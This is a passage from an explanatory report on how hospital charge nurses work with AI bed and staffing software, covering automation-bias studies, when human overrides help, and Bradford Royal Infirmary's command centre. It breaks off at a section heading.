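A study of radiologists found a larger effect under similar conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Every reader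 saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed to the drop.

In one respect, the labour-ward figures may understate how well the nurses judged recommendations. One room on the floor had cardiac monitoring equipment, but the software didn't account for it and sometimes proposed a less suitable room for a patient with a heart condition. Nurses who knew about the equipment rejected these proposals. The researchers had labelled such proposals "good", so at least some of the rejections recorded as wrong were probably right.

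Shah and colleagues also tried the robot on a real labour floor, but only three people used it and they made ten queries. Even if all ten had gone well, the true failure rate could have been as high as about a quarter.

### When a wrong prediction looks like a right one

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which nurses did much worse. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases on a screen and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who turned out to need emergency care and low concern for the others.

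Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. When the predictions were most accurate, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse.

A drop of more than 100% presumably means that participants rated emergencies lower than other cases. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies four points higher than other cases, a 120% drop would leave emergencies rated 0.8 points lower. This fits the finding that participants given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

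Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

Nurses found some cases easy without the algorithm but got them wrong once they saw its misleading prediction, so their mistakes were not simply due to a lack of knowledge. Morey and colleagues found no sign that participants were making less effort or deliberately leaving the decision to the software.

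Most participants were undergraduates, so experienced charge nurses might be better at resisting bad predictions. Charge nurses can also walk over and look at the patient, which participants couldn't do. Staff in a command centre often can't either, so the results may apply well to them.

Doctors show a similar pattern. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, reported by McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians used written cases to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. A standard AI model improved their accuracy, while a systematically biased one reduced it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians tended to follow a large language model even when it was wrong.

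### What makes bad advice detectable?

Whether staff notice bad advice depends partly on how obvious the error is. A charge nurse can immediately reject a recommendation to move a patient to bed 12 if someone is already in it, but has no equally quick way to check a prediction that ward B will be two nurses short at six o'clock.

Hospitals should have the software check for occupied beds and remove impossible proposals before anyone sees them, but the bad proposals that remain will be the ones that are hard to recognise. In the labour-ward example above, removing the infeasible half would have raised the wrong acceptance rate from 12% to 24%, even though the software had improved and nobody's judgement had got worse.

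Errors are also easier to catch if they follow a pattern. A charge nurse may learn that an old rule-based scheduler never accounts for patients in isolation. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), which reports experiments with 80 physicians, notes that AI-based systems make less predictable errors than rule-based ones.

Expertise offers only partial protection against bad recommendations. For *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to judge from photographs whether the skin around a chronic wound had softened from too much moisture. Participants judged six images without help, then six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. The researchers had not told them that the recommendations could be wrong.

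People with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for people without it. "Not sure" counted as half an agreement. Nurses agreed with 39% and physicians with 38%, but after adjustment for training and other factors, physicians agreed about 9 percentage points less often than nurses. People with the training agreed about 12 points less often than those without it, so training seems to matter at least as much as profession. People who thought the system more useful were also more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

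Some participants would have made the same mistake without the AI, so not all of this agreement is overreliance. In a related study by the same group, cited in Tajima (2026), *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, people working without AI were right 79.3% of the time. If the images in the two studies were about equally hard, about 21% of the answers would have been wrong without the bad advice, which would then account for roughly 18 of the 39 percentage points.

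In a later analysis with the same design, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with an incorrect one. The difference in accuracy is less than tenfold. For example, if staff were right 60% of the time with incorrect recommendations, ten times the odds would mean they were right about 94% of the time with correct ones. Correctness of the recommendation had a larger effect than experience (1.89 times the odds) or formal qualifications (1.40 times). Profession had no significant effect this time.

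These results may be compatible with the view of Morey and colleagues that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Kücking and colleagues measured accuracy across right and wrong advice together, so an experienced nurse could score better overall and still be misled about as badly as a less experienced one when the software is wrong. It would be risky for a hospital to assume that its senior charge nurses will catch the software's errors.

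*Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* points out that people with little training or confidence may benefit most from AI support, but are also more likely to accept its mistakes. Similarly, nurses who are new to running a shift may gain the most from the software's recommendations but also be more likely to follow bad ones.

Nurses also need time to catch bad recommendations. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions apply to a charge nurse running a busy ward at 18:30 with a system that has worked well all month. Kücking and colleagues deliberately removed time pressure and competing tasks from their experiment, so nurses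 on a busy ward could accept wrong recommendations more often than the participants did. If a careful check would catch 90% of bad recommendations but the charge nurse has time to check only a third of them, she will catch about 30%.

Finally, staff need information that the software doesn't have. The labour nurses could correct the software about the cardiac room because they knew the floor. A charge nurse who checks a proposal on the same display that the software uses will see the same error. If the record wrongly lists a bed as clean, for instance, she can find the mistake only by calling the cleaner or looking into the room.

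### How accurate would the software have to be?

If staff can't reliably detect errors, the software has to make fewer of them. Tajima used a simulation to estimate how accurate AI would have to be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen limit. The main model is

error = *R* × (1 − *A*),

where *A* is the AI's accuracy and *R* is reliance, the chance that the nurse follows the advice. For a novice nurse with a highly complex task, accuracy must be at least 0.89 to keep errors below 10%, and 0.78 to keep them below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task, the thresholds are 0.81 and 0.54.

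All of these error rates and thresholds come from a simulation, and no nurses took part. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from nine data points in three experiments, in which 3,502 laypeople used software to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and task complexity, so the simulation isn't evidence that experienced nurses make fewer errors with AI.

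The main model also assumes that nurses follow wrong advice as often as right advice. When recommendations are 90% accurate, the novice with a complex task follows about 94% of them, whether right or wrong, so she accepts a wrong one in 9.4% of cases. If she followed only 12% of the wrong ones, as staff did on the simulated labour ward, she would accept a wrong one in 1.2% of cases. She might also reject some good advice, and the harm from that would depend on what she did instead.

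In a variant of Tajima's model, if nurses catch half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% falls from 0.78 to 0.52. The required accuracy depends heavily on how well nurses detect errors, which the simulation can't estimate. A hospital could use the model to see which assumptions most need testing, but it shouldn't use 0.89 as a purchasing standard.

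### Would it help to judge first?

One possible remedy is for the charge nurse to make her own choice before she sees the proposal. The intensive care experiment offers some support for this, since nurses handled some cases well until they saw a misleading prediction.

Suppose a charge nurse has to choose between two options. On her own she picks the right one 80% of the time, and the software does so 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, then in 100 decisions both are right in 72, only the nurse is right in 8, only the software is right in 18, and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in 26 cases, which include 8 of the software's 10 errors. If she made her own choice before seeing the software's, the disagreements would therefore draw her attention to most of its errors.

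A disagreement would not tell the nurse that the recommendation was wrong, because the software is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. She would still have to find out more, for instance by calling the ward or checking the room. If she and the software both relied on the same outdated bed list, they would tend to make the same errors, and fewer of those errors would show up as disagreements.

People may also abandon a correct judgement after making it. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. None of the nursing experiments above compared judging first with seeing the advice first, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, judging first would help charge nurses.

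The main drawback is that a charge nurse who works out her own answer to every proposal loses much of the time the software is meant to save her. It makes more sense to ask for her judgement first on decisions where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as whether to fill the last monitored bed. Hartford HealthCare already does something similar for discharges, where staff compare the doctor's planned date with the software's prediction.

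### Does showing the evidence help?

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Annotations did little to help the nursing students who saw misleading predictions. But LMU Klinikum (2026), a German university hospital, reports a randomised study in which radiologists were most accurate when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step. Other groups received a diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or no AI support.

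The type of explanation may account for the difference. The step-by-step version listed features of the image and reasons to exclude other diagnoses, so radiologists could check it against what they knew. The annotations highlighted relevant data, but they appeared next to a large red bar that already showed an answer. People can also become more accurate overall without rejecting more bad advice, because an explanation can raise accuracy by persuading them to accept more good advice.

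Explanations can even worsen overreliance. Evans (2026) warns that health professionals may trust an inaccurate prediction if its explanation looks satisfactory. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a related concern that language models' fluent, assured text may make an answer seem more reliable than it is, though the review found no study that tested this directly.

For operational recommendations, the most useful evidence is probably whatever the charge nurse can check herself. If the software displays "Bed 12: empty since 09:40, cleaned at 10:05, no cardiac monitor", she may spot an error in any of the three facts, whereas "Bed 12 is an 87% match" gives her nothing to verify. It would also help to list relevant factors the software doesn't use, such as how experienced the nurses on that side of the ward are.

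### Testing people and software together

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that hospitals should test staff and software as a team before they introduce a system. In their method, *Joint Activity Testing*, people work through realistic cases with and without the software. The researchers deliberately include cases where the software performs well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each kind separately. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) says that evaluations must, at a minimum, test people and AI together and cover the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

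Their own results show why an average isn't enough. As a rough illustration, take the middle of each range they report, a 60% improvement with the best predictions and a 108% decline with the most misleading ones. If 10% of predictions were misleading and the rest were good, performance would improve on average by

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 ≈ 43%.

The average would stay positive until about 36% of the predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average would approve the system without learning that the staff's work did more harm than good in one case out of ten.

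The method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the software alone, and designing the test cases takes expertise. Morey and colleagues, who developed the method and are building tools for it, acknowledge these drawbacks. They also warn that no set of test cases covers everything that can go wrong, and that fixing each failure as it appears can introduce new ones. They prefer to use the results to help staff recognise and recover from failures they haven't seen before.

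A simulated ward like the one in Boston would be a good place to run such a test with charge nurses. The bad proposals should all be feasible and mixed in with good ones during the same shift. Each bad proposal could fail to account for one fact, such as that a nurse has never worked in that unit or that a patient's family can't collect her until evening. Some participants should work without the software, so that the hospital can see which mistakes the software causes.

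The test would have to be reasonably large. If 20 charge nurses each judged four bad proposals and together accepted 24% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, and wider if some nurses were much more easily misled than others. A test of that size could distinguish a ward where staff catch most of the bad proposals from one where they catch only half, but it couldn't show which of two similar screen designs works better.

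## When does a charge nurse's override improve the result?

An override improves the result when the charge nurse knows something that should change the decision and that the software doesn't take into account. Without such knowledge, she only replaces the software's forecast with her own, and in hospital studies a good model usually forecasts as well as staff or better. But staff also know things the models miss, and some of the best results come from combining the two, for example by letting staff overrule the software only when they are nearly certain. Most of this evidence concerns forecasts by doctors and triage nurses. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether charge nurses' overrides of bed or staffing recommendations turn out well.

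The main argument for letting a charge nurse override the software is that she may have *private information*, which means facts that a person knows and the software doesn't use. Suppose the software recommends sending a patient home at 14:00, lending a nurse to another ward and putting two men in the same room. The charge nurse may know that the patient's daughter can't come before evening, that the nurse is close to exhaustion after a death on the ward, and that the two men fought last week.

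The main argument against overrides is that a charge nurse may refuse a sound proposal because it makes work for her own ward or sends away a colleague she likes. She may also give too much weight to one recent event. If a patient fell after a move yesterday, she may refuse today's moves even though they are no riskier than last week's.

### The break-even rule

Suppose each recommendation picks one of two options, only one of which is right, and overriding a right recommendation does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. Of 100 recommendations, 15 are wrong, and the charge nurse overrides 20. If 12 of her overrides fall on wrong recommendations, she corrects 12 errors and adds 8, which leaves 11 errors. If only 6 do, she corrects 6 and adds 14, which leaves 23.

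In general, if *h* of her *n* overrides fall on wrong recommendations, the number of errors changes by

(*n* − *h*) − *h* = *n* − 2*h*,

so her overrides help only if more than half of them fall on wrong recommendations.

This standard is hard to meet. If a charge nurse picked her 20 overrides at random, about 3 would fall on wrong recommendations. If she catches 6, she does twice as well as chance but still makes the result worse, because her other 14 overrides replace correct recommendations. The standard also gets harder to meet as the software improves. If only 5 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, 20 overrides will correct at most 5 errors and add at least 15.

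With unequal costs, the break-even point moves. Let *A* be the cost of a wrong acceptance and *R* the cost of a wrong rejection. Overrides then help when *hA* > (*n* − *h*)*R*, or

*h*/*n* > *R*/(*A* + *R*).

This has the same form as the threshold for sending an alert. The table gives the total cost of mistakes in minutes of delay.

| Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Break-even share | No overrides | 12 of 20 correct | 6 of 20 correct |
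|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 300 | 220 | 460 |
| 60 | 20 | 25% | 900 | 340 | 820 |
| 20 | 60 | 75% | 300 | 540 | 1,020 |

If a wrong acceptance is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, even the charge nurse with 6 correct overrides improves the result somewhat. But even the one with 12 makes it worse if a wrong rejection is three times as bad as a wrong acceptance. A hospital should therefore tolerate more mistaken overrides when the recommended action is dangerous or hard to undo.

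Real decisions often have more than two options, and a charge nurse who correctly rejects one bed may choose another bad one. If the bed she chooses instead is right only half the time, 12 correct overrides fix only 6 errors, and the total number of errors rises from 15 to 17. But several beds may be equally suitable, in which case overriding a good recommendation does little harm beyond the time it takes.

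### Her ward or the hospital

The break-even share also depends on whose delays count. Suppose the software recommends sending an emergency patient to the charge nurse's ward, and a wrong refusal would keep that patient waiting another hour. *R* is 60 minutes for the hospital but close to zero for the ward, because the patient waits somewhere else, so the ward's break-even share is also close to zero. A charge nurse who considers only her own ward would refuse whenever there is almost any chance that the patient is a bad fit, even if she estimates that chance honestly.

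A refusal that suits the ward may also be right for the hospital. If the ward's nurses are already stretched, another patient may put the others at risk, and an optimiser that counts only waiting times won't account for this. A manager could compare how often each ward refuses to take patients with how often it refuses to send them away. If the rates are 30% and 5%, the ward may be protecting itself, but a badly understaffed ward would show the same pattern, so it would be fairer to compare shifts with similar staffing.

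*From Coordination to Personalization* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) uses a computer simulation to illustrate how refusals can protect some patients and delay others. The simulated department has three doctors, nine beds and two nurses, one of them slow, and the only task is inserting a drip. The simulation compares a rule under which the nurses take tasks in order of arrival with one under which the slow nurse declines difficult tasks once she learns from her own results that she does them badly. Her refusals cut task overruns from 263 to 65 seconds per shift, but the department served 22 patients instead of 33. Adding a capable nurse to take on the declined tasks reduced the delays.

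The simulation involved no real nurses and no recommendations to override, so it only models the trade-off. The slow nurse never finished a task on time under either rule, so refusing work was bound to reduce overruns. But it seems right that a refusal does less harm when somebody else is free to do the work.

### Forecasting discharge

A charge nurse who rejects a discharge prediction assumes that she can forecast better. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (Wei, Gay and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's forecasts with the discharge dates that clinicians had entered at four teaching hospitals in Oxfordshire, England. A forecast counted as correct if it put the patient's remaining stay in the right one of four bands. For planned admissions, clinicians were right 58.5% of the time and the model 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. For emergency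 admissions, the model did better, at 44.2% against 40.2% for clinicians.

The averages for emergency patients hide large differences between short and long stays.

| Actual remaining stay | Clinicians correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 days | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| 3–6 days | 56.0% | 28.8% |
| 7–14 days | 13.6% | 35.8% |
| Over 14 days | 2.2% | 36.7% |

Nobody knows in advance which stays will be short, so a charge nurse can't simply trust clinicians on short stays and the model on long ones. Clinicians also tended to predict early discharge for everyone, and 54% of their dates for emergency patients were too early. Someone who always predicts early discharge will be right about most short stays without knowing anything special about those patients. A charge nurse should probably trust her own judgment less when she wants to make the model's date earlier than when she wants to make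 it later.

Clinicians had entered dates for fewer than 5% of admissions, mostly patients with longer stays, so the comparison may not hold for other patients. Some entries were careless, since almost 3% of the emergency predictions were for dates that had already passed. Clinicians who knew that a bed depended on their answer might have taken more care.

*Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery*, an older study, compared discharge forecasts that a model and staff made within hours of a patient's arrival. The model predicted the correct day for 46% of 396 patients, and nurses did so for 38%. Among the 159 patients for whom doctors made forecasts, the model was right for 37% and the doctors for 31%, but with so few patients this gap could be due to chance.

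A charge nurse might be able to make up for a weakness in the Oxfordshire model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.80 for emergency patients on the day after admission but only 0.65 after a week. Wei and colleagues explain that patients who stay longer often need social care before they can leave, and the data captured the availability of that care poorly. A charge nurse who has just heard from a care home that a room will be free on Thursday has information the model lacks.

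### Overruling only when certain

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 574 triage nurses at six New York emergency departments predicted whether each patient would be admitted. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time, and a model using triage data and patients' histories was right 85.4% of the time. If the nurses had overruled the model at every disagreement, the final answers would have been their own, and accuracy would have dropped by almost four percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, overriding at every disagreement helps only if the person is more accurate than the software overall.

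Nover and colleagues also tried counting the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's. Accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.7% for the model alone at the same cutoff. But a yes-or-no vote counts the same whether the nurse is sure or guessing, so this test could have missed useful knowledge.

In an earlier study, *Predicting admission at triage*, nurses at one hospital marked the probability of admission on a scale for 1,829 attendances. The nurses were right 79.0% of the time, and a simple score calculated from triage data was right 80.6% of the time. When nurses were at least 95% certain, they were right in 92.4% of cases. For the other patients, they were right in 68.9% of cases, compared with 75.1% for the score.

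Using the score but letting nurses overrule it when they were at least 95% certain raised accuracy to 82.5%, higher than the score or the nurses achieved alone. The published figures imply that nurses were this certain about roughly 43% of patients, that the score was already right for about 88% of those, and that the overrides added about 35 correct predictions among the 1,829 patients. The researchers calculated the combined accuracy from recorded forecasts, so it doesn't show how well nurses would judge their own certainty if an override had consequences. A more accurate score would also leave nurses fewer errors to correct.

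Staff have more to add when the tool is weaker. In *The accuracy of predicting hospital admission*, emergency nurses identified 80% of the patients who were later admitted, while an early warning score based on a few vital signs identified 44%. But the nurses also wrongly predicted admission for 37% of the patients who went home, compared with 24% for the score. If a hospital reserved beds based on the nurses' predictions, more of those beds would go unused.

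People can have information that a tool lacks, even when the tool is very accurate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a test using emergency patients and the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates the risk from bleeding in the gut. The test compares patients who had identical scores but whom physicians treated differently. Those the physicians admitted reliably needed hospital care more often than those they sent home. This shows that the physicians used information the score lacks, but by the break-even rule it doesn't show that they should overrule the score whenever they disagree.

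Some nurses' overrides may also be more useful than others', but a hospital would have to track each nurse over many decisions to find out. This is feasible for admission predictions at triage. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* describes a community emergency department in Ontario with at least 30,000 visits a year and 20 to 30 regular nurses who can do triage. The triage screen asks nurses whether they expect each patient to be admitted, so a nurse might make a thousand or more predictions a year. A charge nurse who overrides recommendations twice a week would need years to build a useful record.

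### How long will the operation take?

Surgery times are easier to study because the forecast for every completed operation can be compared with its actual duration. *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take* (Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,246 operations at three hospitals and found that surgeons underestimated durations by more than 18 minutes on average. The best model had almost no bias but was still off by 32 minutes in a typical case. Duke Health's *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries* reports that its model was 13% more accurate than human schedulers.

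Better forecasts can also help patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management*, a review, describes a randomised trial of 683 patients in which a model predicted surgery times more accurately than the usual method and patients waited less.

Surgeons' estimates are still worth collecting. At a hospital in Amsterdam, Joustra, Meester and van Ophem (2011) found that statistical methods were often more accurate than surgeons' estimates, but that those estimates were among the most important inputs to the statistical models. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (Ibrahim and Kim, 2019) reports a similar result from another hospital. Models that combined physicians' forecasts with other data did best, and simple corrections to the forecasts did about as well. If a surgeon's estimates are always 18 minutes short, for example, the scheduler can add 18 minutes and still use what the surgeon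 knows about the patient.

Surgeons can also learn to forecast better. Medical Xpress' *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024) describes one attempt, in which a long operation counted as accurately scheduled if its actual length was within 30 minutes of the planned length. Charge nurses rarely get this kind of feedback on their forecasts of beds and staffing.

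### Asking for the missing fact

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking experts how much to adjust the software's forecast for information that only the experts have, rather than asking them for a complete forecast.

Suppose a model predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes, but the surgeon knows about scar tissue that will add 30. To give a complete forecast, the surgeon must also weigh the patient's age, the type of operation and everything else the model has already considered. If this typically adds an error of 20 minutes, and the surgeon misjudges the effect of the scar tissue by 10, the combined error is

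√(20² + 10²) ≈ 22 minutes,

assuming that the two errors are independent. If the surgeon gives only the adjustment, the 10-minute error remains. The model could instead give the complete forecast less weight, but it would then also give less weight to the scar tissue.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proved that the adjustment question improves predictions when people weigh information inconsistently. The advantage shrinks as people make larger errors about their private information, and it disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments supported this, but the participants were students and online workers, not hospital staff.

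For a charge nurse, the question could be "Do you know of anything that would delay this discharge?" If she answers "daughter arrives at 18:00", the software can reschedule the transport and find another bed for the next patient. If she can only click "reject", the software might well propose 15:00 next, which is still too early.

The charge nurse also needs to know which factors the model already includes. If she adds an hour because the patient is 85 and the model has already adjusted for age, she counts age twice.

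A list of common answers would save typing. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Aid Discharge Processes* (Safavi, Khaniyev and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, built from data on surgical patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, that identified 65 barriers to discharge. Sixty-five options are too many to scroll through during a busy shift, but the software could offer the three or four most likely for each patient.

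Software can also infer some of what staff know without asking them. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* reports that most models that forecast discharge for a whole hospital score between 0.70 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. One model that also used how often staff updated, viewed or printed a patient's notes scored 0.92, though it covered only each patient's first admission. Collecting this data takes no staff time, but it can't show that a patient's daughter will arrive at 18:00.

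### Learning from reasons

A hospital can also ask the charge nurse for a reason after each override. At 30 seconds each, 20 overrides would take ten minutes. Specific reasons, such as "no cardiac monitor in that room", are more useful than general ones because a colleague can check them. "Patient not suitable" could cover anything from a real danger to a wish for less work.

The hospital should handle each reason for an override according to how long it will remain true. It should note the missing monitor permanently in the room's record so that nobody has to make that override again. An instruction to keep two patients apart should expire when one of them leaves, or the software will accumulate outdated restrictions. If the reason is a ward preference, a manager should decide whether to make it a rule.

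Software trained to imitate overrides would not make these distinctions. It would learn about the monitor, but also that staff on one ward dislike taking patients on Friday afternoons. It is safer to give the software the facts and then test whether they improve its predictions of what actually happens. No published hospital study seems to have tested whether recorded override reasons improve later operational recommendations.

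The nearest evidence comes from courts, where judges often depart from an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Adding facts from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, made a model better at predicting those judges' decisions but worse at predicting the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm. The better judges may therefore have been using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. In another study, the offender's race was among the factors that predicted departures from sentencing advice, and Black offenders received longer sentences. Software trained to copy those departures would have learned the bias too. The comparison with charge nurses is loose, because they make decisions between phone calls while judges work from case files.

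### Judging an override afterwards

To apply the break-even rule, a hospital has to know which overrides were correct, but it usually sees the outcome of only one option. Suppose the software proposes moving 100 patients to other wards and the charge nurse keeps 20 of them. Four of the 20 get worse (20%), compared with four of the 80 who move (5%). This difference doesn't show that her overrides did harm, because she may have kept the sickest patients. Perhaps eight of the 20 would have got worse after a move, and she prevented four of those cases. It's equally possible that all 20 would have done just as well elsewhere. The hospital can't tell from its records which explanation is right.

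The problem is smaller when the charge nurse's decision doesn't affect the outcome being forecast. The nursing leaders in Hu and colleagues' emergency department sometimes called in more nurses than the software recommended because they expected more patients. The number of arrivals would show whether they were right about demand, since extra nurses don't bring in extra patients. Discharge forecasts are harder to check because the charge nurse can affect when a patient leaves. If she rejects a predicted 14:00 discharge and stops chasing the pharmacy, the patient will probably still be there at 15:00, and her override will seem justified.

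Another approach is to compare charge nurses who override often with those who rarely do, across all the proposals they received, not only the ones they rejected. If the roster assigns them similar shifts, their patients should be similar too. But those who override often may also differ in experience or in how they run the ward.

A hospital could test more reliably whether overrides improve results by randomising some low-risk decisions. When a charge nurse objects to a proposal but says she is unsure, and staff can easily undo the move, the software could randomly let her override stand in half of the cases and ask her to follow the proposal in the other half. This would show what happens under the option she rejected. The trial should exclude safety objections. It would probably understate the value of her overrides, because it leaves out the ones she is sure about.

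## Which parts of the charge nurse's work change?

Software for beds and staffing mostly shifts a charge nurse's work instead of removing it. A command centre takes over some of the searching and chasing, but ward staff have to keep records more up to date and explain their decisions more often. They usually still decide which nurse cares for which patient. The best evidence comes from Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, though researchers there spent more time observing the command centre than the wards.

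### What Bradford installed

In *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS*, Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues (2024) evaluated a centre that opened in late 2019. It seats up to 30 people in front of a wall of eight large screens. Software from GE HealthCare uses the hospital's records to update nine displays, called tiles, about every three minutes. One tile shows free, dirty and blocked beds on every ward, and another lists unfinished discharge tasks. Others cover transfers, the emergency department, patients who are getting worse, and patients outside their specialty's ward. Staff elsewhere in the hospital can open the tiles on their own computers and phones.

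Despite the study's title, the software applies rules to current data and raises alerts when something is late or missing. It is simpler than the forecasting and optimising systems described earlier, so the findings may not apply to them.

Senior nurses called site matrons lead each shift in the centre and manage beds for the whole hospital. Bradford's charge nurse, whom staff call the nurse in charge, stays on the ward and hears from the centre by phone or in person.

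The researchers observed staff for 78 hours between July 2021 and March 2022, and interviewed people at Bradford and four senior managers at Huddersfield Royal Infirmary, a comparison hospital 15 miles away. They also analysed both hospitals' records from January 2018 to August 2021. The study began after the centre had opened, so it relies on staff's memories for how they worked before then.

### The shift, task by task

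The "before" column in this table draws on the studies of charge nurses at other hospitals described at the start, and the "after" column draws mainly on Bradford.

| Task | Before | After | Where the work goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Walks round and phones | Can read a display, but still gets calls | Partly to the centre, while the ward must chart on time |
| Forecasting | Estimates who will leave | Keeps each discharge date up to date | The centre adds up the dates |
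| Assigning | Matches nurses to patients | Much the same | Stays on the ward |
| Negotiating | Bargains with other departments | Bargains with someone who can see her ward's figures | Partly to the centre |
| Chasing delays | Phones whoever is late | The centre also chases, sometimes by calling her | Shared |
| Explaining decisions | Answers colleagues who ask | Also answers for old dates and open alerts | Added to the ward |

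**Gathering information.** A site matron can see at a glance which wards have free beds and how many patients are waiting. If a bed stays empty, she reads the waiting patients' notes to find out why and may then ring the ward. But the observers also saw staff phoning wards for figures the system should have supplied, because they wanted up-to-date ones. At one meeting, a senior clinician reported that 24 patients were past their expected discharge date and 62 had no date at all. Those 86 patients would fill more than a tenth of the hospital's beds. The charge nurse therefore still gets many of the calls that the display could have replaced.

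Displays also create charting work. Bradford's nurses used the quickest way they had found to record a transfer, but it didn't trigger the message the software needed, so the bed display was wrong. The hospital had to teach them to record transfers in a way that triggered the message. Another rule flags any patient who has had a clean bed assigned for 30 minutes without moving. If the patient has already moved, somebody on the ward has to correct the record to clear the flag.

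Some people at Bradford suggested that wards delayed updating their records because the centre was quick to send new patients. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened, but charge nurses have a reason to do it. Recording an empty bed at 11:00 instead of 10:00 gives their nurses an hour to catch up, though it also makes the centre's count wrong for that hour.

**Forecasting.** The Bradford bed display uses the discharge dates in patients' records. If it lists a patient who is unlikely to leave that day, the hospital expects ward staff to correct the entry. The charge nurse might once have kept her estimate in her head, but now someone has to record it and keep it up to date. A system that predicts discharges itself, like Hartford HealthCare's, could remove some but not all of this work.

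**Assigning.** None of Bradford's nine tiles assigns nurses to patients, but the centre does consider moving staff between wards. Once, a patient flow coordinator suggested moving a staff member who was watching a patient at risk of falling. The site matron first wanted to know whether the patient had settled, and the two walked to the ward to look.

Central control of beds can make assignments on the ward harder. Nurses interviewed for *Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide "One Bed" Model* worried about caring for patients from unfamiliar specialties and about reaching those patients' doctors. Xiong, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *The working experience of medical staff in the hospital‐wide bed‐sharing mode*, interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and head nurses in China and also found that sharing beds made nursing work harder. Both studies concern a bed-sharing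 policy, which doesn't require software, but software that fills beds across the whole hospital would probably have the same effect. A charge nurse who receives a surgical patient on a medical ward has to find a nurse who can look after the wound and a surgeon who will come to another floor.

**Negotiating.** When a Bradford ward says it can't take another patient because its current ones are too ill, the centre can check how many of them have a high early warning score. One senior clinician described telling a ward that it had only one such patient, and asking whether the real problem was patients who needed a lot of help with personal care. The answer helps the centre decide whether to send a registered nurse or a healthcare assistant. The charge nurse may get more suitable help, but she also has to make a case for any work the score doesn't capture, such as watching a confused patient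 who keeps getting out of bed.

The centre seems to take on the most work in chasing delays. A site matron starts with the list of confirmed discharges, visits the wards from about 09:00 to see what is holding patients up, and returns at about 11:30 to compile a report. In one phone call, a matron offered to move a patient herself. The medical director also reviews patients who are ready to leave but have unfinished tasks, and sometimes finds that staff have done the task without recording it. These visits can help the charge nurse with a delay, or they can just add another person asking about it.

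**Explaining decisions.** One manager said that out-of-date discharge dates could lead to "quite a challenging discussion" between the centre and the nurse in charge, and that ward staff probably saw the system as "a big stick". Centre staff used to come down to the emergency department when a patient had waited two and a half hours without a plan, which upset people there. Front-line staff also reported feeling monitored. Part of the problem may have been that only some of the staff who had to keep the records were trained.

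### Did the hospital run better?

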